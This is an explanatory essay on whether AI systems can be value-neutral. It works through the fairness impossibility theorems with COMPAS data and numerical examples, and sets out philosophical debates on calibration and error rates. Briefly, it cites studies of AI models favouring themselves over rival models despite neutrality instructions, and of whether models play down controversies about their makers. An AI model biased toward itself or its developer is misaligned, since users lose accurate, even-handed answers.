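# Can an AI System Be Value-Neutral? What the Fairness Impossibility Results Show

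## What a claim of value neutrality asserts

A system is value-neutral if it does not favour one contested moral or political value over another. Developers often claim that their AI systems are neutral, and critics just as often deny it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether AI models play down controversies about the companies that built them, notes that many AI companies call their models neutral or say they are trying to make them so. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) contrasts such claims with the view of the writer Cathy O'Neil: "There is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm."

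Part of the case against neutrality comes from mathematics. In the later 2010s, researchers proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold for one decision system when the groups it evaluates differ in a certain way. Proofs of this kind are called impossibility results. A designer who has to give up one kind of fairness to get another seems to take a side, and the resulting system does not look neutral. Whether that inference is sound depends a good deal on what "neutral" means, and the word has at least five meanings that people confuse.

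### Predictive systems and assistants

A predictive system uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely some outcome is. Phillips-Brown describes one that gives each defendant a single risk score to help decide who stays in jail before trial, and another that sorts children in foster care by their risk of abuse if they return to their families. In the second case, someone also has to set the threshold for high risk, which could be a 10%, 20%, or 50% chance of abuse.

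An invented example can help define the remaining terms. Suppose a court's system judges 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 would commit a new crime if released. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 30%. The system flags 310 people as dangerous, of whom 240 would commit a new crime and 70 would not. Those 70 are false positives, and the 60 future offenders the system misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is 70 out of the 700 who would not commit a new crime, or 10%. The false negative rate is 60 out of the 300 who would, or 20%. The predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is 240 out of 310, or about 77%. It has a different denominator from the error rates and matters to different people. A defendant who would not commit a new crime wants to know how often the system flags people like him, which is the false positive rate. A judge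 deciding what to do with a flagged defendant wants to know how often flags are right, which is the predictive value.

A fairness criterion is a measurable condition that compares how a system treats two or more groups. One example is calibration, which applies to the scores behind the flags. A system is calibrated if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. For example, 40% of the men with a score of 40% go on to offend, and so do 40% of the women with that score. A second criterion, equal error rates, is met when neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate differs between groups. A third, equal selection rates or demographic parity, is met when the system flags the same share of every group.

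An assistant is a general-purpose AI model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. It mostly produces text rather than sorting people into flagged and unflagged groups. Its default is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it asks for something else. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected defaults by putting political questions to five models with as little further prompting as possible. The researchers also had one of the models write answers from each side's point of view, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. All of these answers came from ordinary commercial models, and a user can always get a one-sided speech by asking for one, so a claim that an assistant is neutral usually has to be about its default.

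### Five senses of "neutral"

Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values, such as internal consistency, from non-epistemic ones, such as financial interest and political ideology. Only the pursuit of epistemic values leads towards truth. Science is neutral in this sense if non-epistemic values play no part in inference, when a scientist decides what the evidence supports. Douglas explains in *Values in Science* that this ideal of value-free science still allows social and ethical values to decide which projects scientists take up and which methods are acceptable. Phillips-Brown gives the case of a scientist who finds evidence that a pandemic virus came from a great power's laboratory and discards it because she fears that publishing it would spark a global conflict. Her research is not neutral, even though her motive may be admirable.

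Douglas rejects the ideal for a reason that also applies to predictive systems. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough, and Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a disease is usually fatal and has no treatment, doctors may reasonably adopt a new drug on weaker evidence than they would want for a mild disease they can already treat. Worrying more about false negatives than false positives, or the reverse, is a value judgement. Richard Jeffrey answered in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can simply assign them probabilities. A vendor who supplies risk scores and leaves the threshold to the court is doing roughly what Jeffrey recommends. Rudner had anticipated this answer and argued that someone must still decide whether the probability itself has enough support.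 In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas proposes a different ideal that allows values throughout inquiry but limits their role at key points.

Political philosophers ask a different question, whether the state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their rival ideas of how to live. One way to judge this is by what policy-makers intend. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten (2012) says the state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. John Rawls had similarly said that the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine, meaning one religion or whole moral outlook, over another (quoted in Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*). Rawls claimed neutrality of aim, but not neutrality of effect,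 for his own theory of justice.

The plainest sign that a developer intends an assistant to be neutral is an instruction to be neutral. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested such an instruction. The study measured how far ChatGPT and Gemini made associations that favoured themselves over a rival model, then repeated the tests with a standing instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The instruction did very little to reduce the bias. A developer who relied on it would have released a biased system despite intending it to be neutral.

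Intentions are also hard to see from outside, and officials often have several at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives this as the reason some philosophers look instead at the justification officials offer in public. A policy is neutral in justification if the case for it does not appeal to conceptions of the good on which reasonable people disagree. Patten thinks this test permits too much. Suppose legislators have no view on whether the majority's religion is true or valuable, but give it official status because they expect the link to strengthen the state's authority in the eyes of many citizens. Their reason is neutral, yet the state now officially prefers one religion. A company that tuned its assistant towards one party's opinions because most of its paying customers held them would be in much the same position.

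Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), focused on how an action affects the parties. Under his definition, as set out in Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), someone is neutral in the primary sense only if they can affect the parties' fortunes, help or hinder them equally, and do so because the effect is equal. If they help or hinder the parties equally for some other reason, Raz calls this "by-product neutrality". Stray and colleagues have built a version of this neutrality in effect for AI assistants. For a question that divides people into two sides, let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that each side gives to a possible answer. The Pareto frontier is the set of answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. A refusal can favour neither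 side and still fail this standard, because both sides might have preferred a real answer.

Equal effects are hard to define, however, because the parties rarely start from equal positions. Raz borrows a case from Alan Montefiore in which two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. If he stays out of the quarrel, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Raz concludes that acting neutrally is different from acting fairly. He also thought that a judgement of neutrality depends on the baseline used, and that there are always several baselines with no rational ground for preferring one. When Somalia and Ethiopia were at war, Uruguay had no dealings with either. Suppose it could have sold both countries a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If withholding the commodity counts as hindering that country, Uruguay had to start selling it to be neutral. On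 the ordinary understanding, however, starting to sell would have broken its neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the rational expectations of the warring parties fix the baseline. Iwasa answers, with some justification, that expectations vary with people's assumptions. An AI assistant that declines to discuss an election raises the same difficulty, since its silence may benefit the candidate who is already ahead.

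Patten adds that almost no policy has equal effects on every way of life, and that even basic civil liberties do not. He prefers a standard he calls neutrality of treatment, which equalises what the state provides but not the results. For example, a council that opens its field to any team sport has accommodated softball players and cricketers equally, even if there are many softball players and too few cricketers to ever play a game. This is close to even-handedness in an assistant, which means giving requests from opposing political sides answers of equal quality and willingness. One can measure even-handedness from the answers alone, without finding out what readers came to believe.

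Phillips-Brown's own definition, aim-relative neutrality, holds that a system is neutral only if values external to its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. A tour guide's job is to show visitors the local attractions, so a guide who keeps taking them to shops that pay him a commission is not doing that job neutrally. A photocopier that will not copy banknotes is not neutral either, though few people would want it changed. Scientific neutrality is a special case, since science aims at truth and epistemic values are the ones that serve that aim. For Phillips-Brown, a thing's aim is part of the concept of that kind of thing, whatever its owner wants from it. A photocopier that will not copy banknotes is still a photocopier, so its aim is still copying. Likewise, an operator cannot make a search engine neutral by announcing that its aim is profit.

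A system can be neutral in this sense and still have a partisan aim. A program for drafting one party's leaflets could be neutral relative to its aim, but nobody would call it politically neutral. *Corporate Loyalty* in effect takes the aim from the user, since it defines a technology as neutral when it is a tool that furthers its users' goals. Phillips-Brown also separates global neutrality, which excludes external values of every kind, from local neutrality, which excludes only one kind, such as political values or the operator's financial interests. "This assistant is politically neutral" is therefore a narrower claim than "this assistant is neutral", and less is needed to make it true.

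A system can be neutral in one sense but not in another, so two people who disagree about whether it is neutral may both be right. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an automated system that sends the same fine to everyone who breaks the speed limit, including politicians. Its designers favour no one, and only the aim of enforcing the limit affects who pays. But the system cannot be lenient to a driver rushing to see a sick relative in hospital, so the rule is harder on some people than on others.

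### The argument in premises

The argument from the impossibility results to the denial of neutrality has four steps.

1. Some fairness criteria cannot all hold for one system.
2. The designer of such a system must therefore choose among them.
3. The choice rests on contested values.
4. So no such system is value-neutral.

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) proves a general version of premise 1, building on earlier proofs by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and by Chouldechova. The theorem applies when the groups have different base rates and the predictor is neither infallible nor trivial. Common statistical measures then fall into three sets, and if a measure from one set is equal across groups, measures from the other two must differ. The proof needs only the basic axioms of probability and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A real system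 may not meet the theorem's conditions, so testing premise 1 means checking whether fairness criteria conflict in the given case.

Choosing between criteria that cannot all be met tests premises 2 and 3. The law or the purpose of the decision might settle the choice, which would then depend less on contested values than premise 3 supposes.

The five senses matter most in the step to 4, because "value-neutral" in the conclusion could have any of them. A designer might choose between two criteria with no wish to favour anybody, which would support a claim of neutrality in intention but not one of neutrality in effect. Whether an unavoidable choice rules out neutrality must therefore be judged separately for each sense. Phillips-Brown's argument that search engines cannot be neutral relative to their aim also bears on this step.

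The conclusion also covers only "such" systems, meaning those that make predictions about people from groups with different base rates. An assistant answering a question about abortion doesn't flag anyone, so it has no false positive rate. Extending the conclusion to that assistant requires a further argument, and applying the results to general-purpose assistants tests whether a good one exists.

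## Checking whether fairness criteria conflict in a given case

The best-known proofs that some fairness criteria cannot all hold for one system (premise 1) grew out of a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the news organisation tested COMPAS for racial bias. Its reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept only the defendants scored before trial, and matched them to public criminal records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk. The reporters treated any higher score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

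COMPAS flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white ones. It missed 48% of the white defendants who did reoffend, compared with 28% of the Black ones. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that COMPAS had predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants of both races were equally likely to reoffend. This was roughly true in ProPublica's own counts, where 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017) reports in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that other critics of the investigation found that COMPAS also satisfied calibration. Raghavan (2024) points out in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the two sides mostly accepted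 the same facts but disagreed about the right way to measure racial bias.

ProPublica's data contained one serious processing error, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error distorts the predictive values, which depend on how many reoffenders there are relative to everyone else. It has little effect on the error rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction, but base rates taken from its counts, including the ones used below, are probably too high.

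Researchers in educational testing had found the same conflict in the 1960s and 1970s. Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that two leading definitions of a fair test were incompatible unless the test predicted perfectly or the outcome was unrelated to group membership (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*).

### What the two theorems prove

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered systems that give each person a probability of having some outcome. They asked for three things:

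- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The two conditions on averages apply the idea of equal error rates to scores instead of yes-or-no flags. If harmless members of one group get higher scores on average than harmless members of the other, they are disadvantaged much as they would be by a higher false positive rate.

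Under the theorem, all three conditions can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction, meaning that the facts recorded about a person are enough to determine whether he will have the outcome. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everyone a score equal to the shared base rate. Those scores meet all three conditions, but a judge can't use them to distinguish one defendant from another.

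How the scores are computed makes no difference. The proof already assumes that the system knows the true probability for every combination of recorded facts, so a better algorithm working from the same facts would face the same limit, as would a panel of experienced judges who estimated the risks themselves.

Hiding people's group from the system also does not help. The scoring rule in Kleinberg and colleagues' model does not use group membership, and the theorem still holds. Hiding the group is often ineffective anyway, because it can be predicted from other facts. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a slight correlation with being female. One such clue is weak evidence, but a whole browsing history contains enough of them to predict gender quite accurately.

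Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no flags. If a system has the same predictive value in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. The proof is a single equation derived by counting people.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Write FPR and FNR for the system's false positive and false negative rates in that group, and PPV for its (positive) predictive value. There are pN people with the outcome, and the system catches a share 1 − FNR of them. The number of correct flags is therefore (1 − FNR) × pN. There are (1 − p)N people without the outcome, so the number of false flags is FPR × (1 − p)N. Out of all flags, a share PPV are correct and a share 1 − PPV are false, which means that the ratio of false flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two counts into that ratio gives

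FPR × (1 − p) / [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The equation holds separately in each group. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the only term on the right that can differ is p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates differ too.

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 20%. A system has a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. In group A, it catches 400 of the 500 people with the outcome. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all, 100 of them wrongly. Those 100 come from the 500 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is 20%. In group B, it catches 160 of the 200 people with the outcome and flags 200 people in all, 40 of them wrongly.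 Those 40 come from the 800 people without the outcome, so the false positive rate is 5%.

Harmless people are thus four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Someone who objects to this could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% without changing its false negative rate. The system would then flag 160 harmless people in group B as well as the 160 with the outcome, and its predictive value for that group would fall to 50%.

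| | Group A | Group B, predictive value equal to A's | Group B, false positive rate equal to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% |

If we instead lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep its predictive value at 80%, then by the equation 1 − FNR must fall to 20%, so the system would miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who have the outcome. Equal predictive values and equal false positive rates are therefore compatible if false negative rates are allowed to differ.

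The groups scored by COMPAS, like those in the example, had different base rates. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the error rates had to differ at any threshold where the predictive values were equal. She found that the imbalance in error rates persisted across the range of possible thresholds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the gap also remained at every threshold for a calibrated score computed with base rates of 50% and 30%.

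The equation also allows groups with different base rates to have equal error rates and equal predictive values in two cases. In the first, PPV is 100%, so every flag is correct and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. The system can still miss some cases, as long as it misses the same share in each group. In the second, the false negative rate is 100%, so every flag is wrong and the system is useless.

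### Why any two of three criteria conflict

Both theorems leave out equal selection rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that covers the three criteria people most often ask for: equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of them.

The proof depends on a fact about averages. If a group has base rate p, meaning that a share p of its members have the outcome, then any average over the whole group equals p times the average among those with the outcome, plus 1 − p times the average among those without. The two groups' base rates are written p₁ and p₂. The original proof applies this fact to whole distributions of scores, but readers can follow it using ordinary rates and averages.

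Start with equal selection rates and equal error rates. Pick a threshold, and let T be the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags and F the share of people without it whom the system flags. Equal error rates mean that T and F are the same in both groups. The system then flags a share p₁T + (1 − p₁)F of one group and p₂T + (1 − p₂)F of the other. The difference is

(p₁ − p₂) × (T − F).

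Equal selection rates require this to be zero. Because the base rates differ, T must equal F, which means the system flags people who will have the outcome as often as people who won't. If that is true at every threshold, the score carries no information about the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that with unequal base rates, only random selection meets both criteria. In the adjusted version of the two-group example, T is 80%, F is 20% and the base rates are 30 points apart, so the selection rates must differ by 60% of 30 points, or 18 points. The system flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B.

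Now take equal error rates and calibration. If a score is calibrated, its average within a group equals that group's base rate, because at each level the score states the share of people who have the outcome. Let m₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and m₀ the average score of people without it. Equal error rates at every threshold make m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups. So p₁ = p₁m₁ + (1 − p₁)m₀, and likewise for p₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

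p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (m₁ − m₀)

and hence m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this can happen only if everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. That is perfect prediction. Because this step uses nothing but averages, it also proves the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

Equal selection rates and calibration are the quickest pair to check, because they always conflict when the groups' base rates differ, as they do here. If the system selects the same share of both groups at every threshold, the groups have the same distribution of scores and therefore the same average score. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the base rates would have to be equal. Even a perfect score fails to give equal selection rates, since it flags exactly the people who have the outcome, and a larger share of one group has it.

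The words "at every threshold" matter because a court or a bank often uses a single threshold, where some of these conflicts disappear. In the adjusted example, both error rates are 20% in both groups. Of the 500 people flagged in group A, 400 have the outcome, so each gets a score of 80%. Of the 500 unflagged people, 100 have it, so each gets 20%. In group B, 160 of the 320 flagged people and 40 of the 680 unflagged people have the outcome, which gives scores of 50% and about 6%. These scores are calibrated in both groups. A threshold of 40% flags the same people as before, so the error rates are still equal. Raghavan describes a general result of this kind by Reich and Vijaykumar.

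A vendor could therefore truthfully claim both calibrated scores and equal error rates. The predictive values would still be 80% and 50%, and a court that moved the threshold to 60% would flag nobody in group B. Whether two criteria conflict can depend on whether they apply to the scores, to one decision made with them, or to every decision someone might make with them.

### Whether passing a list of tests certifies fairness

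Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan about catching every creature. A vendor therefore cannot certify that its system is fair by publishing a long list of criteria the system meets.

In this framework, each criterion requires some quantity computed from a person's data to have the same average in both groups. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if it does not. The overall difference between the two groups' data can be represented as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion corresponds to one direction in that space and is satisfied when the arrow is perpendicular to that direction. Twenty criteria cover at most twenty independent directions. If the groups' data differ but all twenty criteria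 are satisfied, the arrow must point in some other direction, and a criterion for that direction would fail.

Suppose that everyone in one group has two previous arrests, while in the other group half the people have none and half have four. Both groups average two, so they satisfy a criterion that compares averages but not one that compares the share of people with more than three arrests. Adding the second criterion to the list would detect this difference, but other pairs of groups would satisfy every criterion on the longer list and still differ. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that such pairs exist for every finite list, provided the data can take infinitely many values. They also extend the argument to criteria such as equal error rates, which compare people with the same outcome.

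The classical theorems prove that some fairness criteria cannot hold together. This theorem instead concerns how much we can conclude when a system passes every test on a list. Every criterion on the list holds, and the groups may even have equal base rates, so the theorem does not support the premise that fairness criteria conflict.

The theorem's weak point is that it counts any difference between the groups' data as a possible violation. Suppose a lender's files include applicants' heights. Men and women differ in average height, so a criterion demanding equal average height fails, but hardly anyone would call the lender unfair for that reason. The failing criterion in the proof also depends only on the groups' data, not on what the system decides, so it would fail even for a lender that approved every applicant. The theorem shows that a finite list of criteria cannot certify that two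 groups have identical data, but identical data is a much stronger requirement than most people have in mind when they ask for fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether a difference matters for a decision depends on the application.

The researchers also show that a finite list can be enough when the set of relevant criteria is limited. If the only criteria that matter are weighted sums of, say, ten recorded features, then checking the ten averages is enough to check them all. A short list may also detect most of the full difference between groups. On the COMPAS data, the two best-chosen criteria left only about a tenth of the difference undetected, by the squared measure the researchers use. Reaching that level took 12 criteria on an income dataset comparing men and women, and 30 on Californian income data comparing white and non-white respondents. But those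 criteria are mathematical constructions rather than tests an auditor would think of. When the researchers used simple feature averages on the first income dataset, they needed 34 if they took the features in column order, but only 4 if they began with the feature that differed most between the groups.

A list of passed tests is not enough to show that a vendor's system is fair. The vendor also needs to argue that the tests cover the differences that matter in that setting, and the mathematics cannot supply that argument.

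### Four questions to ask about a system

**1. Do the base rates differ?** If they are equal, the classical theorems do not apply, and any unfairness has some other cause. The answer depends on what the records count as the outcome. ProPublica counted new arrests, and it quotes researchers who suspected that bias within the justice system might distort measured reoffending. Criteria computed from arrest records will conflict whenever arrest rates differ, even if the groups commit crimes at the same rate. Resampling data can also make base rates look equal without making the decisions fairer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The standard measures then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from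 audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants.

**2. Is prediction imperfect?** For anything involving future human behaviour, it almost certainly is. A common measure of a score's accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. In Northpointe's own analysis, COMPAS reached about 0.7, according to Raghavan. A system that only issues flags can escape Chouldechova's result without being perfect if it never flags anyone wrongly, so its false positives are worth checking.

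**3. Which criteria does someone demand?** A conflict requires at least two criteria. If a contract requires only equal selection rates, a designer can meet it, though perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Equal predictive values and equal false positive rates are also compatible if false negative rates may differ between groups. Whoever makes the demand must also specify whether it applies to scores or decisions, and to one threshold or all of them. "The system must be fair to both groups" is too vague to check. How to respond to incompatible demands, including whether to settle for meeting them approximately, is a separate question.

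**4. How large is the gap?** The theorems prove that some gap must exist, but it may be too small to matter. When predictive values and false negative rates are equal across groups, the false positive rates are in the same ratio as the groups' odds, p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. In the example, base rates of 50% and 20% give odds of 1 and 0.25, so the false positive rates differ by a factor of four. If the base rates were 30% and 28%, a false positive rate of 10% in one group would go with about 9.1% in the other. A difference that small would not justify giving up on equal treatment.

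Measured gaps also contain noise, particularly when an auditor divides people by race, sex and age at once and the resulting groups are very small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often report violations in such groups that are essentially due to chance, while fixed cut-offs miss real disparities in larger groups. He recommends replacing the fixed cut-off with a statistical test that accounts for group size.

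The same equation can be used to estimate roughly how much of an observed gap comes from base rates. Across all defendants in ProPublica's data, COMPAS had a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%. If both figures had held for Black and white defendants alike, the false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points. The actual gap was 21 points, mainly because the false negative rates also differed. Assuming predictive values should be equal, unequal base rates therefore explain much of what ProPublica found, but they do not determine the exact figures.

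Gaps between groups can also have causes other than conflicting criteria. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that a system can perform worse for one group because that group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, because there are too few examples of its members to learn from, or because the chosen type of model cannot represent the patterns that matter for them. A developer can often reduce the last two problems by collecting more data or using a more flexible model. If a gap is much larger than the groups' base rates require, the impossibility theorems do not explain the excess.

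## Choosing between criteria that cannot all be met

Suppose a designer finds that two criteria conflict in her system, and that the gap is too large to ignore. If she does nothing about fairness, she usually ends up choosing calibration by default. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, shows that in many settings a model trained only for accuracy ends up calibrated in every group. The closer it gets to the best possible score, the more strongly it violates equal error rates and equal selection rates.

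### Arguing that only calibration matters

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. His argument uses an imaginary case in which the predictions are plainly fair. If he is right, there are far fewer criteria to choose between.

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into room A or room B. To predict whose coins will land heads, a system reads each label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

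Suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 75% and 8 with coins labelled 12.5%, while room B has 10 people with coins labelled 60% and 10 with coins labelled 40%. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
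| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but selection rates, error rates and predictive values differ between them, even though the base rates are equal. The system violates all eleven criteria Hedden considers except calibration. The differences arise because room B has more borderline cases; the system treats everyone the same way. Since a perfectly fair system can violate the other ten criteria, he concludes that none of them is necessary for fairness.

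Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, comes close to reversing this ranking. She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness mostly concerns what we do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. Her belief is the same in both cases, but convicting an innocent person is far worse than wrongly holding someone liable. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which suggests how a system trades one kind of mistake against the other. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, that ratio was 45 to 28 for Black defendants and 23 to 48 for white defendants. The program appears to treat wrongly flagging a defendant as less serious than missing a reoffender when the defendant is Black, and as more serious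 when the defendant is white.

Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead, because error rates also depend on whom the system assesses. Suppose it flags 100 of 500 harmless defendants, who are then jailed. The false positive rate is 20%. If the police arrest 500 more harmless people on very thin evidence and the system clears them all, the rate falls to 10%, but the same 100 people are still in jail. She therefore treats unequal ratios as grounds for suspecting unfairness, not as proof of it, and as a reason to check whether the data are biased and whether the system compounds an earlier injustice. Her example is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against an inmate because abused inmates reoffend more often. The prediction may be accurate, but using it makes him worse off because he was a victim.

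Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness, so the two positions are closer than they first seem. Anyone who investigated the rooms would learn that the coins were handed out at random and stop suspecting unfairness. His case refutes the stronger view that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) argues that equal error rates may still matter for fairness. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from what thousands of other defendants did. The paper compares an insurer that sets a driver's premium from his own accidents with one that uses the accidents of other people his age. It argues that judging someone by other people's conduct is wrong unless something justifies it. That justification may require the harm from mistakes to fall proportionately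 on different groups, which equal error rates might ensure.

Hedden had partly anticipated this. He also imagines a calibrated system that predicts reoffending or loan defaults for people who are then split at random into two rooms. However the system arrived at its probabilities, error rates can again differ between the rooms even though it has treated nobody unfairly because of their room. But he admits that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence how people behave. A defender of equal error rates can reply that fairness requires them between races but not between rooms. The coin case does not rule this out, so the dispute is about whether the same conditions of fairness must apply to every way of dividing people up.

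Calibration is probably not enough for fairness, as Hedden agrees. A system that gave everyone their group's base rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish between members of the same group. Others doubt that calibration is even necessary. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, hold that violating calibration is unfair in some cases and not in others, so an example from one setting does not show whether a violation is unfair in another.

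Even if calibration is the only criterion for scores, people still make a value choice when they decide how to use them. Hedden draws an analogy with a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers, where the best response may be to keep the charge and cut poor people's income tax. Similarly, a government could leave a risk score unchanged and reform criminal justice, pay reparations, or set different thresholds for different groups. All of these are at least as contested as the choice of a fairness criterion.

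### Settling for approximate satisfaction

A designer can also keep all the criteria but require each one only approximately. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell et al., 2023) found that allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria in this way. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026), better models tend to make this easier.

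In the two-group example, a more accurate system would narrow the gap in predictive values. When both error rates were 20% in both groups, the predictive values were 80% and 50%. If the system instead caught 95% of the people with the outcome and wrongly flagged 2% of the others in each group, the predictive values would be about 98% and 92%. Someone who tolerates a six-point gap could call the more accurate system fair by both standards, though predictions of human behaviour are rarely that good.

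Elzayn and Goldin turn this into an exact equation. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group:

**imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (s₁ − s₀)**

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' rates of the outcome among people with the same score. Imbalance is averaged across outcomes and miscalibration across scores, with more weight on those where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. Mean squared error measures how far the scores are from what happened. s₁ is one group's share of the people who have the outcome, and s₀ is its share of the people who do not.

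Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the unfairness budget. It is zero only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, which implies the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness between the two terms on the left-hand side, and one that reduces accuracy increases the budget. In the two-group example from the proof of Chouldechova's result, the budget is about 0.039 when predictive values are equal. Raising group B's false positive rate to match group A's removes the gap in error rates, but the extra mistakes increase the budget to about 0.050.

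The same thing happened with real data. When Elzayn and Goldin penalised a model trained on the COMPAS dataset for imbalance, the imbalance shrank, but miscalibration grew by more. One weakness of the equation is that unfairness against a group in one place can cancel out unfairness in its favour elsewhere, so the total can be small even when the gaps are large.

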